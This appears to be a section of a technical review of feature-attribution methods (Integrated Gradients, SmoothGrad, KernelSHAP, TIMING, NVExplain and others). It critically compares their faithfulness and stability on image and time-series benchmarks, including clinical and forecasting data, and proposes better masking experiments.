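SmoothGrad's maps were cleaner than IG's on all six ImageNet networks and overlapped more with the object. But SmoothGrad did worse than IG on every network in all three masking tests: the insertion test, a similar test that starts from a blurred image, and one that removes pixels. If the insertion test starts from black, IG has an advantage, because it gives black pixels a score of zero and so the test doesn't use early steps to insert them. The cleanliness measure has a weakness too, because it depends on the scale of the scores. It is the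 negative logarithm of the estimated noise variance, so dividing all the scores in a map by ten raises it by 2 without changing the picture.

ERIG improved stability over the next-best method by a factor of about 47 on average (55 on ImageNet and 38 on photographs of pets). In the masking tests, it was 0.44% ahead on average on ImageNet and 0.40% behind on the pet photographs. The ImageNet lead depends on one of the 18 comparisons, the insertion test on MobileNetV4, where ERIG was 16% ahead. In the other 17, it was about 0.4% behind on average.

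The stability factor also needs care. Two of the three stability measures use the absolute change in the scores, which rewards a method for spreading a fixed total evenly over many pixels. On the third measure, shown in the table, ERIG led by a factor of 1.4 to 13, depending on the network. This measure also favours evenly spread scores, since a completely uniform map can change only when its total changes.

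The paper replies that masking tests depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't detect noise that leaves the order unchanged. This is correct. If the scores are 9, 5 and 1, errors of up to 1 in each would change the map but not the test result. But such noise can't explain why a map would look scattered, because bright specks in the background are high scores in the wrong places, which means the order is wrong.

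A test that uses the size of the scores could settle the question. An experimenter would remove many random, equal-sized groups of pixels and compare the sum of each group's scores with the change in the network's output. A uniform map would fail because it would predict the same change for every group. If ERIG predicted the changes better than IDGI, its extra stability would be a sign of accuracy. The paper warns that low noise and high stability don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

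### Gradients against perturbation methods on series

For time series, Löffler and colleagues found almost no correlation among six measures of map quality, including faithfulness and robustness to small changes in the input, so a robust map was little more likely to be faithful. They also warn that masking tests favour methods whose maps resemble the pattern of masking. A test that removes unbroken stretches favours maps that mark stretches over maps that mark single values, and the reverse is true of a test that removes single values.

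Perturbation methods don't use the gradient, so they should do better if the gradient is causing the problem. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) compared 12 attribution methods on six time-series datasets, using a convolutional network and 100 test series from each dataset. Perturbation methods gave smoother maps that changed less when the input changed, and they generally did better when the test added or removed values. Gradient methods were faster and, according to the abstract, had lower infidelity, a measure of how badly the scores predict the effect of changing the input. According to the results section, however, neither group was superior on infidelity.

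One of the tests starts with a series of zeros and restores the original values, highest scores first. The table shows the percentage of values the network needed before 90% of its predictions matched the original ones, so lower is better. The table leaves out the sixth data set, where every method needed only 1%.

| Method | Character trajectories | ECG | Face detection | FordA (manufacturing) | Gestures |
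|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 34 | 32 | 48 | 88 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12 | 11 | 63 | 70 | 12 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 17 | 13 | 2 | 33 | 11 |
| Ablation of single values | 15 | 6 | 25 | 44 | 26 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 8 | 70 | 90 | 16 |
| Dynamask | 55 | 18 | 100 | 50 | 61 |

The plain gradient was among the weakest methods, which Mercier and colleagues attribute to noisy backpropagation. But ablation beat IG on only three of these five data sets, and Guided Backpropagation, also a gradient method, was the best of all 12 methods on face detection and FordA. Its success is surprising because its maps of photographs hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random values. The face detection result is also weak evidence, since the classifier had an F1 score of only 0.60 on a two-class problem. Ablation has an advantage if it replaces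 values with zero, as the test does. Ablation's results are also identical to those of feature permutation in every column, so the two count as one piece of evidence for perturbation methods.

Gradients did better in a study of hospital records. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, trained three kinds of network to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They explained the predictions for about 1,000 patient records per task. A method scored well if removing the inputs it marked as relevant lowered the predicted probability and removing the others didn't.

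IG beat KernelSHAP in seven of the nine combinations of task and network, and it beat LIME and a random ranking in all nine. For the two networks with attention layers, a method that weights the attention maps by their gradients beat IG in four of six combinations. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than the random ranking in three combinations. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP (about eight seconds per patient) and 64 hours with LIME.

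The results of the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. IG also beat KernelSHAP on four of the five data sets in the table. KernelSHAP and LIME remove random combinations of inputs and fit a simple model to the results, which leaves sampling error in the scores when there are many inputs and few samples. Fan and colleagues used only 200 samples for LIME. They didn't test ablation, which has no sampling error and did well in the earlier study. They didn't test the plain gradient or SmoothGrad either, so their results support IG and gradient-weighted attention, not gradient maps in general.

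### A fragmented map without gradients

*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for forecasts. It explains the 72-step forecasts of a network called MOMENT in terms of the last 128 values of the series. Its faithfulness test replaces the highest-ranked lags with the average of the data. A forecast step passes if its value changes by at least a minimum amount, and clearly more than when the test replaces random or low-ranked lags. TimeSHAP is a perturbation method that adapts KernelSHAP to sequences.

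| Data set | Random ranking | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain (semantic flow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical transformer (ETTh1) | 13.9% | 83.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Exchange rates | 17.3% | 83.8% | 67.6% | 88.9% |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0% | 76.1% | 44.4% | 67.1% |
| Weather | 7.4% | 48.5% | 64.8% | 96.3% |

IG passed more checks than TimeSHAP on two data sets and fewer on the other two, and it had the highest pass rate of any method on influenza-like illness. TimeSHAP doesn't use gradients, but its map for the weather data was still scattered over unrelated lags, with a total variation of 0.474, compared with 0.010 for NVExplain's map. Using gradients didn't clearly save time either. On the weather data, IG took 259 seconds and TimeSHAP took 133, probably because IG needs separate gradients for each forecast step, while one run of the model on an altered series gives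 all 72 forecasts.

NVExplain's map was much smoother and also passed more checks, which looks like evidence that cleaner maps are truer. The formula behind the map makes this doubtful. The method slides a window along the series and measures how far the network's internal representation moves at each step. If m is the size of these movements, the score of lag j for forecast step h is

S(j, h) = Σ m_{t−1−a}·exp(−a/s_h), summed from a = 0 to j − 1.

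No term in this sum can be negative, so a larger j cannot lower the score. A softmax then turns the scores into shares without changing their order. If the program follows the formula, it ranks the lags in the same order for every series and every network. The published map gives more weight to recent lags, so the program may number the lags in reverse, but the order would still be fixed.

In that case the test mostly measures whether the forecast depends on recent values, which it usually does. Li and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't compare the method with a ranking by recency alone, though that comparison would be easy. If the recency ranking passed just as many checks, the smooth map's high score would not show how well the method explains the network.

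To settle the wider dispute between gradient and perturbation methods, researchers would need to test the same networks with several replacement values, including some that none of the methods use. They would also need to give each method the same computing time, because KernelSHAP can produce very different maps with 200 samples and with 20,000. If the best-scoring method still changed with the replacement value, as it did for GRAIL, the masking test would be measuring how closely each method resembles the test rather than how faithful its maps are to the network.

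### Effects that cancel

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that earlier comparisons on time series were unfair to IG because removing many values at once lets positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose a model gives a class the probability

p = 0.5 + 0.3·x₁ − 0.3·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ + 0.1·x₄,

and every input is 1, so p is 0.7. An accurate ranking by size starts with x₁ and x₂. Setting both to zero together leaves p at 0.7, so the test concludes that they don't matter. A worse ranking that starts with x₃ and x₄ lowers p to 0.5 and wins.

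Jang and colleagues therefore remove the values one at a time and add up the absolute changes in the prediction, a measure they call cumulative prediction difference. In the example, the accurate ranking scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the other scores 0.2. Their formula adds the changes in all class probabilities, so both scores would double if there were two classes. A second measure removes the lowest-ranked values first, and there smaller changes are better.

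The methods ranked differently under different measures on intensive-care data from MIMIC-III, where the network predicts whether a patient will die. Extrmask and ContraLSP are perturbation methods that learn which values to mask.

| Method | Accuracy after masking 20% at once (lower is better) | Cumulative difference over 50 values (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.013 |
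| Extrmask | 0.932 | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 0.974 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

ContraLSP was the best of 14 methods on the first measure and the worst on the second. Using the sign of the scores in the ranking also made a large difference. When the test masked 10% of the values, ranking IG's scores by size left accuracy at 0.974. Ranking them with their signs, so that the values supporting the prediction came first, lowered it to 0.855, the best result in that comparison.

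The older test is still useful when a doctor wants to know which readings support a prediction of death, because a signed ranking is appropriate there. But it is a mistake to compare one method's signed ranking with another's unsigned ranking. The new measure also has a weakness, because it rewards any order that makes the output swing up and down. Jang and colleagues admit that alternating positive and negative values would inflate the score, and they ask users not to arrange the order by sign.

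### What TIMING changes

Jang and colleagues also changed IG itself. With a reference of zero, ordinary IG scales the whole series up together, so the relations between time steps stay the same along the path. It never shows what happens when part of a pattern is missing, and a series scaled down to a tenth of its size may be unlike anything in the training data. TIMING leaves some stretches at their actual values and scales the rest. If M is 1 for the scaled values and 0 for the others, the score of x_{t,i} is the average, over random masks with M_{t,i} = 1, of

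x_{t,i} · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_{t,i} dα, evaluated at α·(M⊙x) + (1 − M)⊙x,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. By default the masks consist of 50 stretches of 10 to 48 steps. The method draws a new mask for each point on the path, so it needs no more gradients than ordinary IG.

When masks hold some inputs fixed along the integration path, the scores can stop adding up to the change in output. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, ordinary IG gives each input 0.5, which adds up to the output of 1. If x₂ stays at 1 while x₁ rises from 0, x₁ scores 1. When half of the masks keep the other input fixed, each input scores 0.75 on average, and the scores add up to 1.5.

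When the test replaced values with zero, TIMING had the highest cumulative difference on all six real data sets, beating the next-best method by 1% to 110%. Zero is also TIMING's reference value. When the test used average values on the MIMIC-III data, TIMING and GradSHAP both scored 0.250 and IG scored 0.243, with standard errors of 0.015. Keeping whole stretches instead of random single values raised the score only slightly, from 0.354 to 0.366 with zeros and from 0.175 to 0.177 with averages.

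The new measures still have the basic flaw of masking, because they give the network series unlike its training data. Repeating the comparison with realistic replacements for the masked values would show whether IG does better because it identifies the values the network relies on or because it uses the same reference as the test.

### Series with known answers

Jang and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial series in which they knew which cells determine the class. On one data set, Switch-Feature, the ranking reversed again. Extrmask had a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.745, and ContraLSP had a precision of 0.970 and a recall of 0.851. TIMING had the highest cumulative difference, but its precision was 0.926 and its recall 0.434. Extrmask's recall was 0.012 on a second data set, so its success on Switch-Feature did not carry over.

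The reversal can't show which map describes the network. As Jang and colleagues themselves point out, a network doesn't have to use all the cells that generated the class, so a map with low recall can be correct. Settling the dispute requires measuring which cells each network uses as well as recording where the signal is.

Artificial series make this possible without retraining, because the experimenter knows the process behind the background. In the autoregressive process from the 2020 benchmark, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1. Given its two neighbours, a missing value has an average of 0.497 times their sum and a standard deviation of 0.74. Replacements drawn from this distribution match the background's statistics exactly, so the masked series still looks like the training data. The experimenter should replace whole blocks as well as single values,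 because otherwise the neighbouring values could supply most of the removed information, and a cell that the network uses could appear useless.

The effect of each replacement on the network's output would then be the standard for judging the maps at every level of smoothing. As the map gets cleaner, its scores should predict these effects better if smoothing corrects errors, and worse if it hides the network's real behaviour. The answer may depend on the size of the changes, as it did for the rippled line, so the test should include small changes to the values as well as complete replacements.

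The experiment would also need many trained networks. Suppose one method's advantage over another averages 0.01 but varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.05. With five networks the standard error is 0.022, so the worse method would appear better about a third of the time. With 100 networks the standard error is 0.005, and about half of such experiments would detect the advantage.
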